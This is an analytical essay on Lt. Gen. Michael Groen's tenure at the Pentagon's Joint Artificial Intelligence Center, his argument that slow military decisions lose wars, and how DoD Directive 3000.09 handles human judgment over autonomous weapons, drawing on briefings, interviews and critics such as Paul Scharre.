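# Michael Groen on autonomous weapons and human judgment over force

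## Groen's post and the US rule on autonomous weapons

Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen of the US Marine Corps directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office that promoted artificial intelligence across the US military, from 1 October 2020 until he retired in 2022. According to his official JAIC biography, *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen*, he joined the 1st Marine Division in 2003 and became its intelligence officer in 2004. He later headed Marine Corps intelligence, and in 2018 and 2019 he was director for intelligence on the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Immediately before joining the JAIC, he was deputy chief of computer network operations at the National Security Agency. Groen has argued that armed forces that decide slowly will lose wars. That argument is directly relevant to autonomous weapon systems, which,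 once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person.

The Pentagon founded the JAIC in 2018. At first the center fielded AI itself, in areas such as health care and warfighting. Under Groen it became "JAIC 2.0", an "enabling organization" that helped the rest of the department adopt AI. Datar wrote in *Lt. Gen Michael Groen*, a profile for the news site FedScoop, that with the change the center got more money and people, more authority to buy things, and a direct line to the deputy secretary of defense. In 2022 the department merged the JAIC into a larger office under a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.

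Groen could press for more AI in the force, but the JAIC neither wrote the policy on autonomous weapons nor approved any weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of revising the policy, noted in 2022 in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that the policy was older than the JAIC. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the leadership of the Joint Chiefs were responsible for approving weapons.

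### Three kinds of weapon

That rule is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The core is the same in both versions. The later one, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by what is left for a person to do after activation:

- An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".
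- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also picks and attacks its own targets, but its operators can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as a person keeps the choice of target. "Fire and forget" homing missiles belong here.

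The border between the first kind and the last depends on what counts as a specific group, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a podcast interview of March 2026, Horowitz gave Schneider the example of a drone that flies to an area, switches on its seeker and checks one image after another until it finds a Russian tank. Its operator chose the area and the type of target but no particular tank, so the drone is an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definition.

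The Department of Defense requires that all three kinds allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This requirement applies to the weapons' design, and the directive does not specify when a person has to judge or require a person to approve each shot. A weapon that needed approval for each shot would fall outside the department's own definition of an autonomous weapon, and the directive exists partly to set out how autonomous weapons are approved. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 analysis from the think tank CSIS, corrected the common errors that the directive bans autonomous weapons and that it requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in Pentagon policy.

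Horowitz went further in his talk with Schneider, saying that the directive covers how the department develops and fields weapons and has nothing to do with keeping people involved in battlefield decisions. He said that their involvement is ensured by separate Pentagon guidance on the use of force and by international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. He is right about the directive's main purpose but overstates the point a little. The directive also requires the people who authorize or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, and it requires regional commanders to use each weapon only as its testing and approval allow.

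### Testing and senior review

The first requirement is testing, which applies to semi-autonomous weapons too. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Later software changes require new tests. The department defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job.

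Autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all agree. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also look for a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At this stage the reviewers need evidence that trained operators can understand the weapon, exercise judgment over it and switch its functions on and off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A full legal review must also be complete. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who took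 over the JAIC's work, advises the reviewers and has a representative on a working group that supports them, but has no vote.

It is unclear how much this process has restrained anyone. In 2022, a decade after the directive first appeared, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. The services may have built nothing that needed it, or the prospect of review may have deterred them. Lawfare reported that some leaders in the department saw the review as a de facto barrier to autonomous systems. In October 2023, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not say which weapons had gone through the review.

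### The exemption for fast attacks

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The other two are supervised weapons used for defense, where the rule allows for the need to act quickly.

The more important of the two exemptions covers operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In a time-critical attack, a person has too little time to consider each shot. In a saturation attack, more missiles or drones arrive than a crew can handle one by one. One weapon used for such defense is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. Horowitz explained to Schneider that when too many missiles are coming in, an operator can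 switch on an algorithm, and the gun then targets and hits the incoming threats automatically. By his count, some 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, so the exemption allows an old practice. The operator uses judgment in deciding whether to switch the weapon on and, afterwards, whether to leave it on.

The exemption applies only if the weapon targets equipment, such as missiles, aircraft or vehicles, and not people as such, and if an operator can stop it. An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. The testing rules, the legal review and the judgment standard still apply, and the department is supposed to record why it treated the weapon as exempt. An autonomous weapon that searches for targets in enemy territory is not exempt, however fast the fighting, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Anyone who argues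 from speed can therefore cite existing US policy, but only for the supervised defense of bases and vehicles.

### From the 2012 text to the update ordered in 2026

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), with minor changes made in May 2017, was in force throughout Groen's time at the JAIC. The revision took effect on 25 January 2023, after he had retired, so anything he said about the policy as director concerned the older version.

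Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, annotated the revision line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The main changes are in other parts of the policy. He found that the sentence on human judgment was unchanged and that the core definition of an autonomous weapon differed only in replacing "human operator" with "operator", which the glossary defines as a person.

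| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other operational limits |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular formation or flight, never a whole type of target |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Only with people at the same location | Also remote weapons in a network, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles |
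| Changes to an approved weapon | No guidance on which changes need a new review | New review if algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
| Urgent-need waiver | Senior officials request it jointly | Any one of them may request it |
| AI ethics principles of 2020 | Absent | Binding on weapons that use AI |
| Working group to advise on reviews | None | Established |

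Some of these changes tighten the rule and others loosen it. The wider exemption matters most for the argument about speed. Under the 2012 text, a supervised weapon was exempt from review only if people were beside it and could shut it down by hand. The 2023 text drops that condition. For weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, it also leaves out the words about time-critical and saturation attacks, an omission Scharre called interesting. A Department of Defense official nonetheless described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023), however, complained that the department had missed the chance to clear up old ambiguities.

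The directive then stood unamended for more than three years. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. On 24 July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still described the update as forthcoming. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording may want to check whether the Pentagon has since replaced it.

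The memorandum gives no instruction on the phrase about human judgment. It orders faster adoption of AI and an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI to be reliable and controllable. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the secretary in a letter what would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm if the update shortened testing or curtailed the judgment of commanders and operators. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense bill in Congress would put some of the directive's testing rules for autonomous weapons into law, but it does not specify what human judgment would look like.

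### "Judgment" and "control"

Many states and campaigners want the law to require more than the directive does, usually what they call "meaningful human control". At the UN talks in Geneva in March 2026, over 70 states supported such a binding standard, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The US delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

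In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) takes meaningful human control to mean human involvement through the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it. He calls appropriate human judgment less tangible and more permissive, since it concerns only the critical parts of that sequence. A person can therefore finish judging before the weapon is launched. Horowitz's example of a missile that homes on radar shows the difference between the two. A pilot decides that an enemy radar is a lawful target and fires. Some distance out, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, with no supervision after launch. The pilot has certainly exercised judgment, but it is less clear whether anyone controlled the strike, because, as Horowitz told Schneider, the radar might be on top of a school.

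A strict control standard could thus cover weapons that the United States has used for decades and intends to keep. American diplomats also have broader objections, according to the Lieber Institute. They argue that international humanitarian law already requires human judgment when an attacker must tell civilians from combatants, weigh civilian harm against military gain and take precautions. They also argue that no single threshold would suit both a ship's defense against drones and an armed drone circling over a city, and that too much attention to control over machines may obscure the responsibility of the people who use them. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, defends the US approach. He argues that the standard is met if the use of the weapon follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack, and that direct control of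 every step "would be impractical".

This flexibility makes the standard vague, and even sympathetic readers interpret it differently. The Lieber Institute takes it to mean that operators must keep the ability to intervene and override when necessary. The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions off. But its definitions include operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so the text does not rule out others that nobody can call back after launch.

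Deveraux, writing in January 2026 for himself and not the Army, wants the department to define the phrase. The directive uses "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, yet a commander who wants to know when an autonomous weapon may be launched will find little beyond an instruction to use appropriate care and obey the law, which would apply to any weapon. He proposes defining the standard through four things the military would settle beforehand. Operators would need certification on autonomous weapons. Authority to release the weapons would range from a joint task force for the most controversial to a brigade or even a battalion for the least. Staffs would work through a checklist of restrictions for each mission, including flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may run without human contact. Commanders would be accountable for attacks that went wrong under set rules on reporting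 and investigation, perhaps with a database like the military's for aviation accidents. A lawful attack planned this way by a trained and certified staff would meet the standard of appropriate judgment.

That would give soldiers a rule they could apply and investigators could check, which the present wording hardly does. It would also settle the argument in favor of decisions made before launch. Deveraux wants the department to treat design, tasking and use as a single loop, "precluding the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". Under that definition, every weapon would count as being under human control, however poorly its operators understood it. Protection would have to come from the training, release rules and mission limits, and would depend on how well the department designed them.

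## Groen's argument that slow decisions lose wars

Groen set out his main worry on 6 November 2020, five weeks into running the JAIC, at CSIS's online event *Enabling the 21st Century Operator* (2020). He began with 1914, when cavalrymen with lances rode at machine guns in the first months of World War I. They were "citizens of the Industrial Age", he said, who knew about engines, trains and telephones but had not worked out what these meant for war. Groen thought the same was true of people who use information-age devices every day. Smith, a reporter for the news site MeriTalk, quoted him as wanting to avoid lancers riding into machine guns "or the Information Age equivalent of that". The trade news site Breaking Defense took that equivalent to be a force that plans and commands in the traditional way against an enemy with AI.

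As an intelligence officer in Iraq and elsewhere, Groen saw how staffs traditionally coordinated intelligence, firepower, troop movements and supply. They worked slowly, by hand and in separate compartments. He recalled briefing commanders from a color-coded chart made the day before, which no longer matched what the enemy was doing. Small units went into dangerous places without current intelligence. When they came under fire, they often had to radio for help and wait while a headquarters worked out how to support them. American forces could usually survive such delays against the Iraqi army or the Taliban, but Groen warned that the delays would be more dangerous against a modern, well-armed enemy.

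In an interview later that month, reported in Defense One's *More Computers Would Bring Military AI Along Faster, New JAIC Chief Says* (2020), Groen complained that too many decisions were "seat-of-the-pants". Such decisions cause delay, even if they sound quick, and leave a lance corporal in the middle of nowhere wondering who sent him there. Rather than have commanders rush, Groen wanted them to use data to answer basic questions, such as whether a unit was ready, what supplies it had and how soon its wounded could reach a doctor.

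### The battle of tempo

Groen began his January 2021 op-ed, *Uncle Sam Needs AI, ASAP*, with a fictional after-action report, the review a unit writes after a fight. The defeated force had coordinated its campaign through chat rooms and email. It could never act on a target soon enough after detecting it, and by the time it understood one fight, the enemy had moved on to another, so from then on it only reacted. Because the report is fiction, it illustrates his claim but is not evidence for it. To speed up decisions, he proposed "Decision Engineering", in which commanders list the decisions they make, work out what data each one needs, and arrange to have that data in time.

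Breaking Defense also published a three-part interview with Groen that month. In the first part, he described a present-day command post, with tents full of people on phones and email and perhaps hundreds more watching video for targets. He said a staff that works this way gives the enemy the advantage in tempo, and a commander who loses "that battle of tempo" will "just fall further and further behind". He also called such a headquarters a "rocket magnet" because it is easy to find and hit. With AI to watch the video and track friendly units, the headquarters could shrink and the commander could see the whole battle at a glance.

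Groen's claim about falling behind rests on the idea of a decision cycle, the time a force takes to observe, understand, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed the idea from jet dogfights in the Korean War and called it the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide, act. The side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before the other side's orders take effect. Those orders no longer suit the situation, and the slower side falls further behind with each round.

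The interviewer brought up Boyd and the fall of France in 1940. The French had more tanks than the Germans, and mostly better-armed ones, but German commanders decided faster and had put radios in every vehicle they could. This example supports Groen's argument better than his own example of lancers facing machine guns in 1914, since faster reports would hardly have saved the lancers. The events of 1914 support a broader warning that armies can have a technology for years and still misjudge what it will do in battle.

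In another part of the interview, Breaking Defense's *Building JADC2*, Groen said that people who know how to fight should shape Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the planned network for sharing data among all the services. Much of his case for AI had nothing to do with combat. The last part of the interview, Breaking Defense's *AI Can Save Taxpayers Money* (2021), dealt with helicopter maintenance, audits and personnel files.

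### China's target of 2030

In March 2021 Groen told a defense industry audience that China aimed to be dominant in AI by 2030, while the Pentagon was already drawing up budgets that ran to 2027. To a Marine, he said, that was "danger close", the term for fire that lands near one's own troops (Defense One, *China Is ‘Danger Close’ to US in AI Race*, 2021). At a conference on 30 March he called obsolescence the biggest competitive threat. *Lt. Gen. Michael Groen Says DOD Must Avoid AI Obsolescence* (Chelednik, 2021) quotes his forecast that "faster than us, will beat slower operations". Johnson, also of MeriTalk, reported that Groen saw "no place on a battlefield" for a process without some automation or use of data.

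On 9 April Groen briefed the press with Robert Work, who spoke for the National Security Commission on AI. The phrase "machine speed" comes from this briefing, where Groen used it in passing while discussing money. According to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he said the department had to modernize for warfare at machine speed while budgets tightened, which made AI "doubly necessary".

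Groen's evidence about China mostly concerned its ambition. He cited Beijing's declared aim of leading in AI by 2030, how easily Chinese companies' inventions reach the Chinese military, and forecasts that AI could add up to 26% to China's economy and up to 15% to that of the United States. Work cautioned reporters at the same briefing that China was not ahead overall. The commission judged that the United States led in talent, hardware and algorithms, and China in data, applications and integration. Work added that a country planning to lead by 2030 knows it does not lead yet. Groen agreed that the gap was very hard to measure. This evidence gives the Pentagon a fair reason to adopt AI sooner, but little indication of how quickly Chinese commanders would make decisions in a war.

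### The argument in steps

Put together, Groen's remarks make the following argument:

1. War against a modern enemy will move much faster than the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did, and will extend to space and computer networks.
2. A commander with outdated information gives orders for a situation that has passed, and falls further behind with each round.
3. American staffs gather and share information largely by hand, too slowly for such a war.
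4. AI can do this work far faster, and businesses already use most of the technology.
5. China intends to lead the world in AI by 2030 and is moving the technology into its armed forces.

He concludes that the United States must build AI into its command, planning and support now or risk defeat.

None of these steps requires a weapon that picks its own targets. Groen mostly wants to speed up the work that people do before a decision. At the April briefing, a reporter asked how AI might have helped with the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Groen talked about knowing where enemies, friendly troops and civilians were, and about weather and supplies. When he came to firing safely and at good targets, he said AI could "help with the information flow that informs that decision-making".

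The op-ed goes further in two passages. In one, the fictional force loses partly because the link from its sensors to its weapons is too slow. In the other, Groen describes a fight in which "minutes or even seconds are the difference between victory and defeat". A staff with minutes to decide can use better information, but seconds are too short for anyone to deliberate.

### How much time is left for people

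An invented example shows when faster information protects human judgment and when it does not. Suppose a staff needs 10 hours to collate its reports, and its officers then need 2 hours to deliberate and choose a plan. If the enemy moves every 4 hours, it will have moved three times by the time each plan is ready.

If AI cuts the collation to 30 minutes, the officers can keep their 2 hours for judgment and still finish an hour and a half before the enemy's next move. Their information is also fresher, and they could deliberate for longer than before.

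Then the enemy gets similar tools and moves every hour. After 30 minutes of collation, the officers have at most 30 minutes left before the next move. If they still take their 2 hours, the enemy will have moved twice before they finish, and the officers will be almost as far behind as they were without AI.

| Invented case | Enemy moves every | Collation takes | Time left for people before the next move |
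|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working by hand | 4 hours | 10 hours | None |
| AI collates | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| AI collates, enemy speeds up | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| AI collates, enemy speeds up again | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | None |

The officers' time to deliberate is the interval between enemy moves minus the time collation takes. As long as the enemy takes at least two and a half hours between moves, these officers can deliberate in full, and Groen's argument gives no reason to reduce human judgment. Below that, they lose a minute of deliberation for every minute the enemy saves. Even if collation were instant, they would have only the interval itself. When that is too short, they would have to deliberate less, settle more in advance, or let software choose. Defenders of ships and bases already face this problem, which is why the directive exempts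 some supervised defensive weapons from senior review.

### An old idea and unready technology

Within weeks of the CSIS talk, a critic in the magazine The Diplomat (2020) called Groen's basic point valid but his claims for AI too ambitious. The US military had tried to take advantage of the information revolution before. The idea of using networks to act faster than the enemy became popular around the 1991 Gulf War. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces kept detailed databases of insurgent attacks, and a Pentagon research agency funded Nexus 7, a project that combined satellite images with other data to help commanders in Afghanistan.

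The critic also doubted that the technology was ready. Software still had trouble recognizing targets in radar images, and machine translation was not good enough to follow intercepted messages in real time. The services had not agreed on common data standards, which JADC2 needed to make serious use of AI.

Groen agreed with much of this. He told Breaking Defense that common data had to come first. In March he complained to his industry audience that the military still flew hard drives to remote bases because that was quicker than connecting its networks. He warned at CSIS that AI was "not a panacea". But he blamed the slow progress on a failure to use technology that already existed. His best example was a helicopter squadron that had recorded its maintenance on tablets. A model trained on the records identified an engine as at risk, and mechanics found it about to fail.

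That is one success, reported by the man promoting the program, and it involved an engine, which does not try to deceive anyone as an enemy would. The critic had asked about finding targets and understanding intercepts, which are harder and matter more to the battle of tempo. The complaint about translation has become outdated since 2020. Earlier attempts still give good reason to doubt that buying AI will make a staff fast, though they do not show that slow staffs are safe.

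### When both sides speed up

Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, accepts that speed is an advantage but worries about what happens when everyone pursues it. Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that there was no arms race in the usual sense, since AI research took only about 0.7% of the US defense budget. He saw a security dilemma instead, in which one country's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. If one side automates to react faster, as in the invented example, its rivals have less time and automate too. Neither gains a lasting lead, and both end up with less human control.

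Scharre argued that the pace could at some point push people out of decisions altogether. Political leaders would then command forces that act faster than the leaders can decide, and would find it harder to limit or end a war. He compared this with stock markets, where high-speed trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading automatically, but no regulator has authority over states at war.

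One reply that Groen's remarks allow is that commanders will not use AI they do not trust. He told his March audience, which included a Defense One reporter, that ethical rules and testing create this trust, and he rejected the idea that they slow the United States down. Scharre also expects armed forces to want reliable systems and control over their own troops. But he quotes Work, who asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they’re bad." A commander who is losing may use a system he distrusts because waiting looks worse. Commanders would be even more tempted to let a system act alone if they trusted it.

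The second reply is that Groen wants to get information faster to commanders who still make the decisions. Scharre's own forecast supports this for the near future. In October 2025 he told his interviewer, Rodriguez, on the 80,000 Hours podcast that over the next five to ten years armies might cut the time from a satellite image to an artillery strike from hours to minutes, with people still engaged in many operations. He thought machines might outpace people across a whole battlefield in 30 or 40 years. AI cannot shorten every delay, because missiles and aircraft take time to arrive and even a lightning invasion takes days. He expected people to lose their role in decisions much sooner in cyberspace, where attacks can take seconds.

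This reply holds only while the intervals stay long enough, and the United States does not control them alone. An enemy facing a faster American force may also be unable to tell whether the speed comes from better briefings or from automatic firing, and may prepare for automatic firing. In his remarks while at the JAIC, Groen treated speed as something the United States must match, and said little about how the other side would respond.

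Scharre advised governments to invest in testing, to keep effective human control over combat, and to avoid talk of an AI arms race that might tempt others to cut corners. Groen's warnings about 2030 are in some tension with the advice about arms race talk, though he always defended testing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since taken the case for speed further than Groen, who had made trust a condition of using AI at all. According to Lawfare, Hegseth ordered the military to put AI into various systems because "speed wins", and said it must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than AI that is imperfectly aligned with people.

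## What Groen has said about autonomous weapons and the human role

Groen has said little in public about autonomous weapons, mostly while answering questions about other subjects. His most specific remark is in the Defense Department's *Top Defense Official for Artificial Intelligence Briefs Reporters* (2020), a video of his 24 November press briefing. Jackson Barnett of FedScoop asked what people across the department needed to understand about AI. Groen listed what troops wanted from it, including supply data, remote medical triage and automatic threat detection on bases. He said they also wanted more precise weapons that would guide on command to "human-selected targets".

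Such weapons are semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, and the United States has had them for decades. Groen did not say that weapons should never select their own targets, and an item on a wish list does not limit what else the military may build.

At the same briefing, Brandi Vincent of Nextgov asked how the JAIC would bring ethics into its shared platform for developing AI, and why Groen thought this mattered. He admitted that he had not always thought so, and said he had an "epiphany" when he took the job. He compared AI ethics to the law of war, which has built checks into how American forces choose targets. AI principles would do the same for software. Users would keep a system within the limits of its testing and be able to turn it off, and in some cases they could check its confidence in an answer. These are sensible precautions, though a system can report high confidence in a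 wrong answer, and they don't settle when a person has to make the decision.

Groen did not mention Directive 3000.09 in either answer or at his April 2021 briefing. Press reports of a third briefing, in June 2021, do not quote him on it. Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's acting director before Groen, gave the center's position in July 2020. He told reporters that many of its products would go into weapons, that none of these were autonomous weapons at that point, and that the directive still governed the work. Groen inherited that position, but we can only guess whether he thought the directive was too strict, too loose or about right.

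### China, Russia and the "ethical baseline"

On 9 April 2021 Luis Martinez of ABC News asked whether AI would help China grow from a regional power into a global one. According to Rev's transcript, Groen replied that China was exporting autonomous systems into ugly conflicts with "no ethical baseline, no sets of controls, no transparency". He named no buyer or product, so nobody can check the accusation. "Autonomous systems" is also a broader term than "autonomous weapons" and would include a scout drone that flies itself.

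In his opening statement that day, Groen had credited the United States with a "rock solid ethical baseline" that drove its testing, policy and, ultimately, trust in AI. This compares American principles with Chinese conduct. A fair comparison would need evidence of how American forces applied those principles, which the department had adopted only the year before.

Martinez's second question, to Robert Work, was about the human element in AI and people's worries about its use in weapons. Work talked about who was ahead in AI, the telecoms company Huawei and technical standards. The moderator then moved on before either man had answered the question. Work came closer to answering later, when a reporter asked about the bin Laden raid. He said machines should do the hard number crunching and leave the human commander to exercise initiative and a grasp of the broader strategy. Only Work made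 this point that day, though Groen has since said similar things.

Sydney Freedberg of Breaking Defense asked which recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI the department accepted and which it did not. Groen could not think of any that "we don't agree with". The commission's final report, published the month before, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could reliably verify one and partly because the commission expected Russia and China to break their commitments. It judged that well-designed and properly tested autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law, provided that a human commander or operator authorized their use. It also wanted the United States to affirm that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Moscow and Beijing.

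Groen's answer commits him to very little of this. He had just told Freedberg that the military was to lead on close to a hundred of the recommendations. The department was already acting on about half of them, or slightly more. It had no plan yet for a second group, and a third contained ideas that it had not considered before and would have to study closely. He could hardly have endorsed proposals that his own staff had yet to study. The examples he then gave were about shared technology, ethics, organization and training. A treaty ban was a matter for diplomats, and Work, the commission's vice chair, was standing beside him. At most, one can infer that Groen had no objection he wanted to raise in public to the commission's view of a ban.

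In an email that June, which Tadjdeh (2021) reported in National Defense magazine, Groen wrote that the Russian military wanted to lead in "weaponizing AI technology". A study that the JAIC had commissioned from CNA, a research organization, identified more than 150 Russian military systems with AI in various stages of development. That figure includes any military system that uses AI, so it doesn't measure how many weapons could choose their own targets.

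### "Teeing up good decisions"

Groen held the third briefing on 24 June 2021 with his heads of testing and of responsible AI (DVIDS, *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Holds News Conference*, 2021). According to Defense Daily, he explained that the services developed or led most of the AI that runs specific systems, including weapons. One example was an algorithm that helped steer the radar of a U-2 spy plane in December 2020. The JAIC concentrated on decision support, which Groen described as "teeing up good decisions for commanders".

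His reason for this choice was practical. He said decision support matched "the maturity of AI technology today", and the department would later expand into other functions. Those he listed were fairly harmless, such as moving supplies and working out how weather and terrain would affect maneuvers. But a limit based on the maturity of AI changes as AI improves, and it has improved greatly since 2021. Groen gave no principle that would keep the choice of targets with people once software could do it well.

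The National Interest's *Is the Pentagon Prepared for Lethal Robotic Weapons Systems Unconstrained by Ethics?* attributed to Groen the worry that an authoritarian state such as Russia might attack with AI weapons free of ethical limits, and that American forces might be unable to respond in kind. The reporter, not Groen, added that Pentagon doctrine requires a human to always be "in the loop", which is a common mistake about the directive. According to a War on the Rocks article on myths about the policy, the term "loop" suggests continuous human oversight that even existing conventional weapons do not have.

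Groen's own words in the National Interest piece are more optimistic. He said that the United States and its partners "gain tempo and speed and capability" by building in ethics from the start. Sixteen nations had joined a partnership on defense AI on that basis. He does not explain in the quotation how ethics makes anyone faster, but his earlier remarks about trust suggest that a commander who trusts a tool loses no time checking its work. This is plausible, but people can also come to rely on a machine too much in this way.

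By May 2022 Groen was about to retire, and the JAIC was about to be absorbed into a larger office. Speaking about what AI was for at an Atlantic Council event on 25 May, he said that people talked about killer robots but "the reality is much more mundane". According to C4ISRNET's *AI less about ‘killer robots,’ more about Pentagon transformation, Groen says*, he meant that the Defense Department should transform itself as businesses had. The article gives some support for his description, reporting that the Government Accountability Office had counted at least 685 AI projects at the Pentagon as of April 2021, only a handful of them for major weapons systems. But the full portfolio was undisclosed, and a count of projects gives a maintenance tool the same weight as a missile. Groen was describing what most of the department's AI did in 2022, and he made no promise about the rest.

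### The human mind "on a pedestal"

Since retiring, Groen has talked more about the human role and hardly at all about weapons. In early 2025 he told Suzanne Kelly, in The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*, that Americans still pictured AI as a scary thing with "its own will". He said that conversation had been useful while people were getting used to the technology, but they had to be past it now. He wanted the military to practice with AI on real problems rather than "fixate on policy and technology and culture".

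He also told Kelly that China had excellent science but applied it badly. He thought Chinese officers had to rehearse seizing Taiwan over and over because they could not think through an operation while carrying it out. In 2021 he had worried about the efficiency of an autocracy, but by 2025 he saw rigid thinking as its weakness. He still warned that Chinese forces might be good enough. If he is right, the judgment of American commanders is an advantage, and the United States would be foolish to replace it with automation.

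Groen's fullest account is in an undated Janes podcast, *Knowledge to understanding and how to get there*. He wants to put the commander's mind "on a pedestal", above the repetitive work of collecting and sorting reports. If a report mentions three enemy tanks, an experienced officer recognizes their battalion, remembers that it was hit yesterday and concludes that it is probably low on ammunition. Groen calls this understanding, as opposed to data. If machines keep the picture of the battlefield up to date, the commander can spend the day anticipating the enemy and preparing one ambush after another. Groen said machines can help with that too, for instance by working out how an enemy attack would go. But he leaves judgment and understanding to people. He said that a language model "doesn't understand anything at all", and that an AI cannot discount a doubtful source as an intelligence officer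 would.

This argument is a stronger case for the human role than his 2021 remarks, because it relies on what people do better and not only on the immaturity of software. But it still depends on people's abilities relative to software's, which can change. An AI system can already compare sources and lower its confidence in one that has been wrong before. If software comes to judge a battle better than most colonels, the same argument will favor letting software decide. Someone who wants people to decide regardless needs a different reason, such as responsibility for the dead, and Groen did not offer one.

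Two of Groen's remarks on the podcast are hard to reconcile. He said that a commander who asks whether there is enough ammunition for an attack and gets a yes should move on: "I don't need to know how or why". Yet he would not send a commander to lead a group of ships into the South China Sea without knowing exactly what the machine was doing "underneath the hood". Perhaps he meant that specialists should study the system beforehand so that the commander can rely on it in battle. He did say that a new model needs tuning before anyone uses it in combat. But he added that war changes so much that people must keep their fingertips on the machine the whole time, and he did not say which people he meant.

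Sean Corbett, one of the hosts, then asked what he called the critical question: "At what stage does the human need to be in the loop?" He and his co-host, Harry Kemsley, discussed which level of command should decide, and the first of the podcast's two parts ended before Groen replied.

### When software prepares the decision

Groen served as intelligence officer to General James Mattis in the 1st Marine Division, and he told the Janes hosts how they argued over reports. Groen would explain what he thought a report meant, and Mattis would reply that he had seen something else and read the report differently. Mattis could disagree because he had information of his own and an officer who was willing to argue.

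A commander whose reports all pass through one system is in a weaker position. He still chooses the plan, but the software has already selected which reports to show him, which to play down and which enemy units to rank as threats. If it has left out a report that would have changed his mind, he will not know to ask for it. Corbett raised a similar worry when he asked who would vouch for the data points that drive a decision.

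How much this matters depends on the decision. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, notes that armed forces find AI appealing for tasks including logistics, recruitment, intelligence and targeting. A mistake may lose a fight if the software is estimating ammunition, or kill a family if it is listing targets. Software that only nominates targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if the person depends on it heavily. Groen's preference for decision support over killer robots therefore doesn't settle how much of a decision to kill the software has in effect made.

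Psychologists call the main danger automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, and some could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most.

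If the same holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could leave them more gullible than none at all. Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not train anyone, so their experiment cannot establish that, but it does suggest that the content of training matters. Groen told the Atlantic Council that the JAIC had spent a lot of time teaching people that AI extends their abilities as a car does. Training also needs to let officers see the system fail.

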